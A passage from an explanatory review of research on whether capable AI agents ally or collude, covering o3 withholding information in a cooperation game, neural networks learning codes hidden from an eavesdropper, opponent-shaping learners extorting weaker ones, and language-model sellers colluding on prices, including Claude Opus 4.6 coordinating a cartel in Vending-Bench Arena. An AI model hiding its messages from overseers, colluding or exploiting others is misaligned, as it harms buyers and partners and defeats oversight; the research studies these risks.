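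The measure of influence is also ambiguous. It divides the strength of the links an agent type initiates by the strength of those it grants to others. A type can therefore score highly either because others want to work with it or because it grants little when they ask. Suppose a strong type and a weak type each initiate half the total link strength, but the strong type grants only 40% of it and the weak type grants 60%. The strong type scores 1.25 and the weak type 0.83, even though both are equally popular.

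Even a real preference for strong partners wouldn't necessarily mean that strong agents favour each other, since weak agents might also prefer strong partners. Distinguishing the two requires the average strength of links from strong to strong, strong to weak, weak to strong and weak to weak. Zhang and Krishnamurthy estimate such averages for their mathematical model, but their main results add them up by type. The data to test directly whether agents favour partners of similar capability may therefore already exist.

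### Whether capable models make good allies

A strong partner is useful only if it cooperates. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents cooperate when they lose nothing by helping. Ten agents worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed which agents held each piece. An agent could send copies of its information for free, but it earned revenue only from tasks it completed itself. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

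The best strategy, which was easy to find, was to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task once it is ready. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models tested, reached 79%, the highest of any model.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between cooperation and capability, which they measured by how highly people rated the models' answers in a public comparison. But with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study shows that a capable model can be a bad collaborator, but its sample is too small to show whether capable models generally are.

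To separate unwillingness from incompetence, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. If a program answers every request, a model can fail only by making poor requests or not submitting its work. If a program makes the requests instead, most of the remaining failures should come from a model not sending what others need.

| Model | Normal play | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
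|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

*Percentage of the tasks completed by the simple program.*

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini understood the task but withheld information. The evidence is strongest for o3, which answered only 60% of requests in normal play. Explicit talk of withholding or bargaining appeared in 39% of its private notes and in none of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and nothing to bargain for.

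The conclusion is less convincing for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in normal play, but its performance fell from 50% to 17% when a program took over the asking. If automation had only removed its mistakes in asking, o3-mini should have done at least as well as before. The program asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, and the volume of requests may have changed how o3-mini behaved.

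All ten agents in each run used the same model, so no agent had to choose between strong and weak partners. The results are still relevant to whether agents form alliances because they are similar. Being copies of the same model wasn't enough to make ten o3 agents cooperate well, although the argument that similar agents will cooperate also requires them to know that they are alike.

Withholding information from everyone makes o3 a poor teammate, but it could still be willing to join a smaller alliance. Its notes describe holding information back until others replied. In a mixed population, an agent that shares only with those who can offer something in return might trade mostly with the most capable agents and leave the rest out, even if it had no preference for strong partners. A version of the game with several models could test this by recording which requests each agent answered.

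When Yadav and colleagues gave agents a small bonus, worth a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of information they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half of the maximum. Secret alliances like those in Liar's Bar also offer their members a private gain, so a model's failure to help others without a reward doesn't reliably predict whether it would join such an alliance.

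## Training experiments on private signals and on learners of unequal skill

The models in Liar's Bar already knew English, and the researchers gave them a secret channel. Most agents in the experiments below learn their codes or strategies through training, so these experiments can show what rewards alone produce.

### How a code emerges

In the simplest signalling game, one agent sees an object and sends a signal. A second agent sees the signal and several objects, and both agents score if it picks the object the first agent saw. At first the signals mean nothing. When the second agent happens to pick correctly, training makes both agents slightly more likely to repeat what they did, and over many rounds the signals acquire fixed meanings. Researchers call this emergent communication because, as *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) explains,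 the code results from the pressure to succeed and is not designed by anyone.

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), an early example with neural networks, uses a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden takes one of three prisoners, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. The switch is the prisoners' only means of communication. The prisoner sees the switch, may flip it, and may announce that all three have now visited the room. The group gains 1 point for a correct announcement, loses 1 point for a wrong one, and gets nothing if six days pass without an announcement.

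A signal is worthless until somebody understands it. If one prisoner flips the switch to show that two have visited and the next one ignores it, nobody earns anything, and training gives the first no reason to do it again. The most successful method solved this by connecting the networks during training:

1. A prisoner's network sends a number instead of a simple "on" or "off", and the program adds some random noise to it.
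2. The next prisoner's network uses the number to estimate how many points each of its options will earn.
3. The program compares the estimates with the points earned and works out how the receiving network should change to reduce its error.
4. It then traces the error back through the message to work out how the sender should have changed the number, and adjusts the sender too.
5. After training, the program rounds every message to "on" or "off". Little is lost, because the noise has already pushed the numbers towards two extremes.

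Three prisoners learned an optimal strategy within 5,000 games. After the second day, the switch's position showed whether one or two prisoners had visited so far. A prisoner that found the switch at "two" on its first visit was the third to visit, so it made the announcement.

With four prisoners, networks that learned separately did no better than prisoners without a switch. The best results came from training copies of one network together and passing corrections between them. A single developer can do this easily, but rival developers would have to cooperate, so such codes are more likely between related models than between strong models from different labs.

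The prisoners had no reason to hide their code, and Foerster and colleagues worked it out from 1,000 sample games. A code can still exclude outsiders by accident. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) notes that agents adapting to each other drift away from shared language, and treats this as the harmless version of a private code.

### Keeping a listener out

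Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, added a listener that was not supposed to understand the code. They trained three networks called Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice receives a random message of 16 bits (zeros and ones) and a random 16-bit key, and turns them into 16 numbers. Bob receives the numbers and the key and tries to recover the message. Eve receives only the numbers and tries to recover the message too.

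Training reduces the number of bits that Eve gets wrong. For Alice and Bob, it reduces Bob's error plus a penalty of

(8 − e)² / 64

where e is the number of bits Eve gets wrong. The penalty is zero when Eve gets 8 bits wrong, as it would by guessing. Making Eve get all 16 wrong would be a mistake, because Eve could then flip every answer and be completely right.

Alice and Bob trained on one batch of messages, then Eve trained on two, and the cycle repeated. In one successful run, Bob learned to read Alice's messages and Eve gradually improved too. Around step 10,000, Alice and Bob's code changed in ways Eve couldn't follow. By about step 15,000, Eve was doing little better than guessing.

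The researchers then tested the codes from the 14 of 20 runs that had not already failed. For each, they stopped training Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch. The original Eves had got more than 7.3 bits wrong, but the best new Eve in each run averaged only 6.1. In ten of the 20 runs, the best new Eve still got at least six wrong. A code that one listener cannot read may therefore be partly readable to another that has had more time to study it. For the same reason, a weak overseer's failure to read a message is little evidence of whether a stronger one could.

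Eve's skill mattered only because the codes were imperfect. If Alice had flipped each message bit where the key had a 1, the result would have looked random to anyone without the key, however capable. Bob didn't need to be more capable than Eve to read the messages, because it had the key.

Abadi and Andersen also tried a version in which Alice and Bob shared no secret in advance. Bob had a secret key, and a fourth network turned it into a public key that everyone could see. In most runs, a new Eve could read the messages nearly as well as Bob. One code withstood five new Eves but failed after Alice and Bob trained further. Two capable agents with no shared secret would be in a similar position if they had to invent a code. If they could run standard encryption software, they could keep even a very capable outsider from reading their messages, although the outsider would see that they were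 hiding something.

The researchers in this experiment rewarded secrecy directly. Eavesdroppers alone may have much less effect. In *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025), simulated creatures signalled the location of bricks to each other, and letting enemies overhear made only a slight difference. The paper cites an earlier simulation in which eavesdropping predators reduced the share of creatures that signalled only from 100% to 95%.

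*Evolution of Cooperation Via Covert Signaling* (2015) models individuals that can signal openly or covertly to potential partners. Covert signals do well when signaling is easy, because they don't put off dissimilar individuals who might still be useful partners. Open signals do best when covert ones are unreliable and communication is rare. By the same logic, strong agents that still want to trade with weak ones may have another reason to hide an alliance. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can coordinate through hidden messages, for example in *For Your Eyes Only* (2026).

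### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

An agent can also gain an advantage by predicting how others will learn. An ordinary learner treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment and looks for the best response. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) designed LOLA, a learner that expects its opponent to learn too.

Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that determine the two players' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ for the total reward each player expects. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁ while θ₂ stays the same. LOLA adds a second term. If each strategy is a single number, the rule is

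change in θ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

where δ and η set the size of the steps. The last factor measures how a change in Player 1's strategy affects what Player 2 will learn next. The factor before it measures how much a change in Player 2's strategy is worth to Player 1.

For example, let θ₁ be how readily Player 1 repays cooperation and θ₂ how often Player 2 cooperates. Suppose repaying more readily lowers Player 1's reward at a rate of 1, so an ordinary learner would do it less. Suppose also that Player 2's cooperation raises Player 1's reward at a rate of 3, and that repayment strengthens Player 2's incentive to cooperate at a rate of 0.5. If η is 1, the second term contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which exceeds the direct loss of 1, so a LOLA learner would repay more readily.

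Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3.

| Pair | Average score of a LOLA learner | Average score of an ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | – | −1.99 |
| Two LOLA learners | −1.04 | – |
| One of each | −1.28 | −1.54 |

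Two ordinary learners nearly always end up defecting. Two LOLA learners usually arrive at tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. When a LOLA learner plays an ordinary one, the LOLA learner scores higher, but the ordinary learner still scores more than it would against another ordinary learner.

If agents could choose their partners, the ordinary learners would do worse, since both types score highest with a LOLA learner. If two LOLA learners left mixed pairs to play with each other, their scores would rise from −1.28 to −1.04, while those of the two ordinary learners left behind would fall from −1.54 to −1.99. This change would satisfy both of Foxabbott and colleagues' inequalities, although the LOLA learners would have done nothing to the others except leave them. But the researchers assigned the pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that learners would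 make this choice.

More sophisticated learners didn't always do better. The researchers also built a learner that expects its opponent to use LOLA. Against a LOLA learner, it scored −1.17 and its opponent scored −1.14, both worse than what two LOLA learners score against each other.

LOLA also had direct access to its opponent's strategy. In a harder game, agents could cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour. LOLA learners with this access picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% when they had to infer the other's strategy from its behaviour. Seeing the other's strategy made cooperation easier, as it did for programs that read each other's code.

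### Why skilled learners need unskilled ones

Two LOLA learners cooperate even though each assumes that the other is an ordinary learner it can steer, behaviour that *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant". Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues offer an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024). A learner that anticipates its opponent's learning will extort an ordinary learner, cooperating just enough to teach it to cooperate while keeping most of the gain. When two extorters meet, each gives the other an incentive to cooperate more, so extortion gradually turns into cooperation.

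Meulemans and colleagues found that in groups with both types, skilled learners cooperated with each other and extorted the ordinary ones. The skilled learners had to infer which type they were facing from the other player's behavior. This is close to the pattern that the coalition worry predicts, in which agents recognize how skilled others are and treat them differently as a result.

But when the researchers removed the ordinary learners from training, the skilled ones defected against each other. Extorting ordinary learners had taught them that their behaviour could change someone else's. LOLA learners don't need ordinary learners as partners because each calculates how an ordinary learner with its opponent's current strategy would respond. If LOLA looks too many steps ahead, this hypothetical learner stops resembling the real opponent, and both players try to extort each other and score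 badly.

The researchers also used a two-player version of the river-cleaning game Cleanup. Skilled learners extorted ordinary ones into doing more of the cleaning, but the ordinary learners still earned more than they did with partners trained by other methods.

### Repeating the experiment with language models

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got similar results without a special learning rule. They used small networks that predict sequences, as language models do, and can therefore adapt to a partner within a game. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against simple strategies with randomly chosen settings. The learners came to cooperate with each other.

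As in the previous study, cooperation collapsed when the researchers removed the simple strategies. It also collapsed when they told each learner at the start who its partner was. A learner that has to work out its partner's strategy adapts during the game, so its partner can influence it by rewarding cooperation. Telling the learner who its partner is reduces its need to adapt. In this experiment, then, making partners easier to recognize made skilled learners less cooperative, whereas the coalition argument assumes that recognition helps cooperation.

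In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two players that ran on the same small language model, gemma-2-2b. The ordinary learner updated after every game of 20 rounds. The other player, called a shaper, updated only after five games and saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its own play changed its opponent's.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners got 1.00 point each per round. An ordinary learner paired with a shaper got 0.10, while the shaper got 3.96. During training, the shaper first cooperated enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then slowly stopped cooperating itself. Unlike LOLA's partner, this opponent would have done far better with another ordinary learner.

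The same skill helped both players in Stag Hunt, a game in which players score highest by taking a risk that succeeds only if both take it. Two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points each, while an ordinary learner and a shaper got 3.96 each. Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't pair two shapers in their main experiments, so these results show what a skilled learner can do to an unskilled one but not whether two skilled learners would cooperate.

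Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested cooperation between similarly trained models. They first trained several open models to maximise their own rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items. The models started out fairly cooperative but became greedy, and could then exploit OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was too cooperative at low reasoning effort. A generally advanced model can therefore still be an easy target in these games.

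The researchers then trained models with a method called Advantage Alignment. When a model has been doing well recently, the method favours actions that also benefit its partner, and when the model has been doing badly, it favours actions that make the partner worse off. Models trained this way cooperated with each other and punished greedy players. An ordinary learner trained against one of them moved towards cooperation that benefited both. Skilled learners therefore don't have to exploit unskilled ones, and their behaviour depends partly on how developers train them.

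All these games have only two players, so none can show two skilled agents acting together against a third. When an unskilled learner loses, a single opponent has exploited it.

### Seven models and a scarce resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a larger group of seven agents. They repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points, that could serve between one and six of them at a time. If the resource could serve every agent that tried to use it, those agents each gained a point and the others each lost one. If too many tried, the payoffs were reversed.

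Each agent ran on a very small language model, which read how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number. A separate program turned this prediction into a probability q that there would be room. Every agent also had a disposition p between 0 and 1, and it tried to use the resource with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If q was 80%, an agent with a disposition of 1 followed the forecast and tried 80% of the time. An agent with a disposition of 0 did the opposite and tried 20% of the time.

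Johnson switched three features on and off to create five levels.

| Level | Different models | Learning from rewards | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "intelligence" in the paper's title refers to these levels, not to the models' ability. Level 1 overloaded the resource least often when it was scarce, while Levels 4 and 5 did best when it was plentiful.

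Groups, which Johnson calls tribes, existed only at Level 5, where an added program created them. It tracked each agent's loyalty to its group and moved disloyal agents to the group whose disposition was closest to their own. The agents usually split into two groups of three with one left over. In a typical run with room for two agents, the split took about 50 rounds.

| Agent's model | Parameters (millions) | Starting disposition | Group |
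|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (second copy) | 124 | 1.00 | A |
| GPT-2 | 124 | 0.83 | A |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 | 0.67 | A |
| OPT-350M | 350 | 0.50 | Alone |
| OPT-125M | 125 | 0.33 | B |
| Pythia-160M | 160 | 0.17 | B |
| Pythia-410M | 410 | 0.00 | B |

Membership followed the dispositions that Johnson had assigned. The three largest models ended up in three different places, so the groups didn't form by size. Model family doesn't explain them either, because OPT-125M joined the two Pythia models instead of OPT-350M. (The GPT-2 models did stay together, but Johnson had given them the three highest dispositions.)

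This is weak evidence against agents grouping with others of similar capability, because the grouping program compared dispositions, not ability. Capability could have affected the groups indirectly if better forecasters had learned to trust their forecasts more, but all seven models were tiny by current standards and may have differed little in skill.

The groups also did little to explain who won. When the resource could serve only one agent, agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84% of rounds at Level 5, even though too many agents tried to use it in 92% of rounds. Such agents also won very often at Level 4, where there were no groups. Grouping reduced overload when the resource was scarce, because all seven agents were then less likely to try at once. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form groups like these without the added program.

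## Pricing algorithms in markets with unequal sellers

Competing sellers face a kind of repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They all earn more when everyone charges a high price, but each can gain by undercutting the others. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, which is called tacit collusion.

When all the sellers in a market keep prices high together, they form a cartel, and buyers pay more. This is collusion, but it isn't a strong-strong coalition, because the weak sellers share the gains. To learn about strong and weak agents from such markets, one has to look at unequal sellers and see who ends up with the money.

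### How simple programs learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two programs set prices over and over in a simulated market. The market used logit demand, a standard formula in which most buyers choose the cheaper product but some stay with a dearer one. If seller i charges p_i, its share of the potential buyers is

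q_i = e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (1 + the sum of e^((2 − p_j)/0.25) over all sellers j)

The 2 stands for the quality of the products, the 0.25 for how different they seem to buyers, and the 1 for the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a seller earns p_i − 1 on each sale. With 100 potential buyers, the profits per period are as follows.

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
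|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

The competitive price is 1.47, because neither seller could gain by changing it if they met only once. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price earns 7 more for one period. But if this sets off a price war that lowers both prices to 1.47, each seller earns 12 less than at the monopoly price in each period of the war.

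The programs start out knowing none of this. They use Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table of how much it expects to earn, now and later, from each possible price in each situation, where a situation is the pair of prices from the last period. In every period, a program does three things:

1. It looks up the last period's prices in its table.
2. It usually picks the price with the highest entry for that situation, but sometimes picks one at random. Random picks become rarer over time.
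3. It sees its profit and adjusts the entry it has just used.

The adjustment is

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry for the new situation)

where α sets how fast the program learns and δ how much it cares about the future. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, so the table has 3,375 entries. Since a situation includes the rival's last price, a program can learn to charge one price after the rival has kept its price up and another after the rival has cut it.

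Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the sellers' average profit, π_N their profit under competition and π_M their profit under monopoly. If each seller in the table above earned 28, the profit gain would be (28 − 22) / (34 − 22), or 50%. The programs reached between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented.

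High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a badly trained program might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. So the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, typically from 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this punishment made the original cut unprofitable. When the researchers removed the programs' memory or made them give little weight to future profits, so that punishment couldn't work, prices fell close to the competitive level.

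These programs are far simpler than any language model, so tacit collusion doesn't require much capability. But they needed hundreds of thousands of periods of training, and each learned mostly how to deal with its own partner rather than how to recognize a good one. When trained programs faced new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before recovering.

### A weaker seller's share

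Pricing algorithms also colluded when the sellers were unequal. In one test, one seller's costs stayed at 1 while the other's fell as low as 0.25. At that level, the lower-cost seller would have made 72% of the two sellers' sales under competition. The profit gain was still 71%, compared with 85% for equal sellers. The higher-cost seller received a disproportionate share of the gain.

The two sellers would earn the most in total if the efficient one sold more and the inefficient one sold less, perhaps so much less that the inefficient one earned less than it would under competition. In an ordinary cartel, the efficient seller could pay the other to accept that, but these programs had no way to make payments, so they settled on prices that reduced total profit and left more for the weaker seller. A weak seller that can spoil the arrangement by cutting its price has bargaining power, just as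 a weak player does in a game where any two of the three players can win.

Both sellers ran the same learning program, so they differed in their costs but not in their capability. Calvano and colleagues called diversity among pricing programs an important open issue.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market concerns petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes the four signs used in that study: how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to the oil price and to the weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks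 of each other. About 20% of stations met this test.

Stations that buy pricing software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their profits. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many stations of the same brand had adopted, assuming that brands' head offices help pay for the software. By this method, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by about 15%.

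Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both adopted pricing algorithms, by 28% in Assad's early estimates. In later estimates for markets with two or three stations, margins rose almost 40% when every station adopted them. Stations in those markets also became quicker to respond to a rival's price cut with their own, but no quicker to follow a price increase. This is consistent with the punishment Calvano and colleagues saw in their simulations.

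Markets with three stations are the most relevant to the question of strong and weak agents. If two stations have the software and the third doesn't, the two could in principle profit together at the third's expense. But the study's later summary, quoted in Harrington (2024), reports that margins in these markets rose only if all the stations adopted. This is evidence against a profitable alliance between the two adopters, but it isn't decisive. Profit could have shifted from one station to the others without changing the market's margin, and the researchers had to guess which stations had adopted. They also couldn't see whether rivals had bought the same software, so similar software could explain the result as well as skilled software could.

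### A seller that changes prices faster

Speed is a capability that is easy to observe in markets. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) compared the prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers. Two could change a price within an hour, one did so daily, and two did so only once a week. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

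A small example shows how speed can produce this pattern. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells

12 − 2 × its own price + 1.5 × its rival's price

If the two sellers choose prices at the same time, each charges 4.80 and earns about 46. Suppose instead that one can change its price only on Sundays, while the other can respond at once. The slow seller knows the fast one will match any cut with a cut of its own, so it has less to gain from low prices. Its best price is 5.74, and the fast seller's best reply is 5.15. The slow seller then earns about 47 and the fast one about 53.

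Both sellers are better off, the fast one by much more, and buyers pay higher prices. Neither seller has punished the other or agreed to anything, and Brown and MacKay regard this as competition rather than collusion. Their model, fitted to the five retailers, implied that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%.

A strong seller therefore doesn't need a strong ally to keep prices up. Brown and MacKay (2023) show in *Collusion and Coercion with Naive Rivals* that a seller with fast enough pricing can keep them up alone, even if its rivals don't think ahead. Such a seller is also hard to spot because, as MacKay and Brown told the British competition regulator, it has the lowest prices and so may look like the most competitive seller in the market.

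### When the outsiders do better than the cartel

Large sellers sometimes form a cartel without the small ones, which sounds like a strong-strong coalition. But the small sellers often gain from it.

Suppose two large sellers and a small one offer the same product, which costs 5 per unit to make. Buyers will buy 100 units at a price of 10, or 80 units at 15. The small seller can make only 20 units and always sells all of them. The large sellers agree to cut their sales from 40 units each to 30, which raises the price to 15.

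| | Price | Each large seller's profit | Small seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cartel | 10 | 40 × 5 = 200 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| With the cartel | 15 | 30 × 10 = 300 | 20 × 10 = 200 |

The large sellers' profits rise by half, while the small seller's profits double. Every seller gets the higher price, but only the cartel's members have to sell less to maintain it.

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, analysed the general case, in which a cartel sets the price and a fringe of outsiders takes that price as given. They found that sellers in general gain from the cartel and that the outsiders reap a disproportionate share of the benefits. One might expect every member to leave and become an outsider. But a seller that leaves also weakens the cartel and lowers the price, which may cost it more than it gains. In the example, if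 a large seller goes back to selling 40 units and the other does the same, both are back at 200. The researchers proved that if a market has a limited number of sellers with the same costs, there is always some cartel that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

A cartel of the two large sellers meets Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion only if the buyers count as the victims, because none of the sellers loses. The large sellers could harm the small one by cutting prices below its costs until it closed, but that is a different strategy, and they would lose money while pursuing it.

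Cartel members may also have to favour a less reliable partner to keep it from leaving. In the model in Liu's *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (2024), the sellers that care least about the future start with the largest market share and give it up to more patient sellers only gradually.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without hundreds of thousands of periods of training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They told each copy to maximize its long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with the other seller. The copies couldn't communicate, but each saw both sellers' past prices and could leave itself notes for the next period. Within 300 periods, the copies were charging well above the competitive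 price.

Small changes in the wording of the prompts had large effects. Some sellers received a prompt that stressed profitability, and others received one with a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both groups charged more than the competitive price, but the first group's profits came close to those of a monopoly. The sellers' notes suggested concern about price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the game and replaced a seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The seller then set substantially higher prices.

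A much stronger model behaved similarly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, using the prompt that had brought GPT-4 close to monopoly profits. GPT-5.2's average price was 1.79, and its profits work out to a profit gain of about 43%, so the newer model colluded less, if anything.

Some ability does seem necessary. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested five models as the only seller in a market, where the task is just to find the most profitable price. GPT-4 found it in all three attempts, and the other four models never did. Fish and colleagues cite a similar finding about people. In a study by Han, Huffman and Liu, managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices up, while those with lower skills undercut more, started more price wars and earned less.

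But the seller that keeps prices up doesn't always earn the most. When one GPT-4 seller had the prompt about profitability and its rival had the one about undercutting, the first charged more and earned less. Both ran on the same model, so the difference in earnings came from one sentence in their instructions.

### Who keeps prices up and who profits

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended this to markets with four sellers, each running on one of four models from different developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. The sellers couldn't communicate. Lee tested eleven kinds of market: four in which every seller used the same model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models. Lee ran each kind of market 20 times, with 200 periods per run.

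With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows the average profit gain over the last 50 periods, for the whole market and for the sellers using each model.

| Models in the market | Whole market | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model only | – | 72% | 79% | 24% | −15% |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 88% | 95% | – | – |
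| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 59% | – | 87% | – |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | – | 27% | 39% | – |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 52% | – | – | 17% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | – | 25% | – | −32% |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −11% | – | – | 26% | −48% |
| All four | 2% | 9% | 16% | 12% | −29% |

In markets with only GPT sellers, the average price was 2.62, so high that many buyers bought nothing. GPT's negative figure therefore doesn't mean that it competed hard. Its prices also kept drifting, and two GPT sellers were enough to stop most markets from settling on a price.

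A seller can profit from a rival's high prices, as DeepSeek did against Gemini. DeepSeek got into price wars with its own copies and earned little. Gemini always started at 3.00, and markets that included it tended to settle at higher prices. When the two competed, Gemini ended up charging 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. By charging six cents less, DeepSeek reached a profit gain of 87%, while Gemini got 59%, less than it earned among its own copies.

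The two-model markets produced a consistent ranking, in which DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order when all four models competed, except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. The evidence that mixing models changes the overall level of collusion is weaker, because none of the effects in two-model markets remained statistically significant once Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

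Lee compares this to price leadership, in which a leader keeps the price up and its followers take the sales. The comparison fits the division of profits, but it is less clear that the high prices were collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense. After the first 30 periods, Gemini answered a new undercut with a price cut only 22% of the time, and Claude 18%. With so little punishment, undercutting should have been profitable. If three sellers hold the monopoly price and the fourth drops to 1.50, its profit per 100 potential buyers rises from 20 to 34. Some sellers may have kept their prices high because they had stopped experimenting. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

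On the table's averages, Gemini and Claude would each do best with the other if sellers could choose their competitors, which hints at how selective partnerships could arise. But each would be choosing a rival that keeps its prices up, not necessarily a capable one. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so that the four would be similar in scale and cost. The experiment therefore compares how the models tend to set prices and can't show what happens when a strong model competes with a weak one. Adding a large and a small model from each developer would begin to separate the effect of capability from that of pricing tendency.

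In a market like this, a seller can do little to favour strong rivals over weak ones, because it posts one price for everybody. When one seller in the example cuts its price to 1.50, the profits of all three rivals fall from 20 to 8, whichever models they run on. Strong sellers could favour each other only if they could treat rivals differently, for example by dividing up customers or by negotiating a cartel by email, as language models have done in simulated businesses.

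## Simulated businesses and marketplaces run by language models

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation built by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, language models run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They can email each other, trade goods and transfer money, so a seller could treat its rivals differently, for example by keeping a truce with one while fighting a price war with another.

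### How the simulation works

The arena builds on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which each model runs a vending machine on its own. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's spot. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, and even trusted ones can go out of business. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

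The instructions tell the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. The arena also scores each model individually, so a model gains nothing from a rival's losses unless those losses bring it customers or cheap stock. The solo test is also useful because it measures capability at nearly the same job.

### The rounds of 2026

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. According to the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" It was clearly stronger than at least one of them, since Futurism reports that it averaged just over $8,000 in the solo test, against just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. But the cartel included every seller, so this wasn't a case of stronger agents allying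 against weaker ones.

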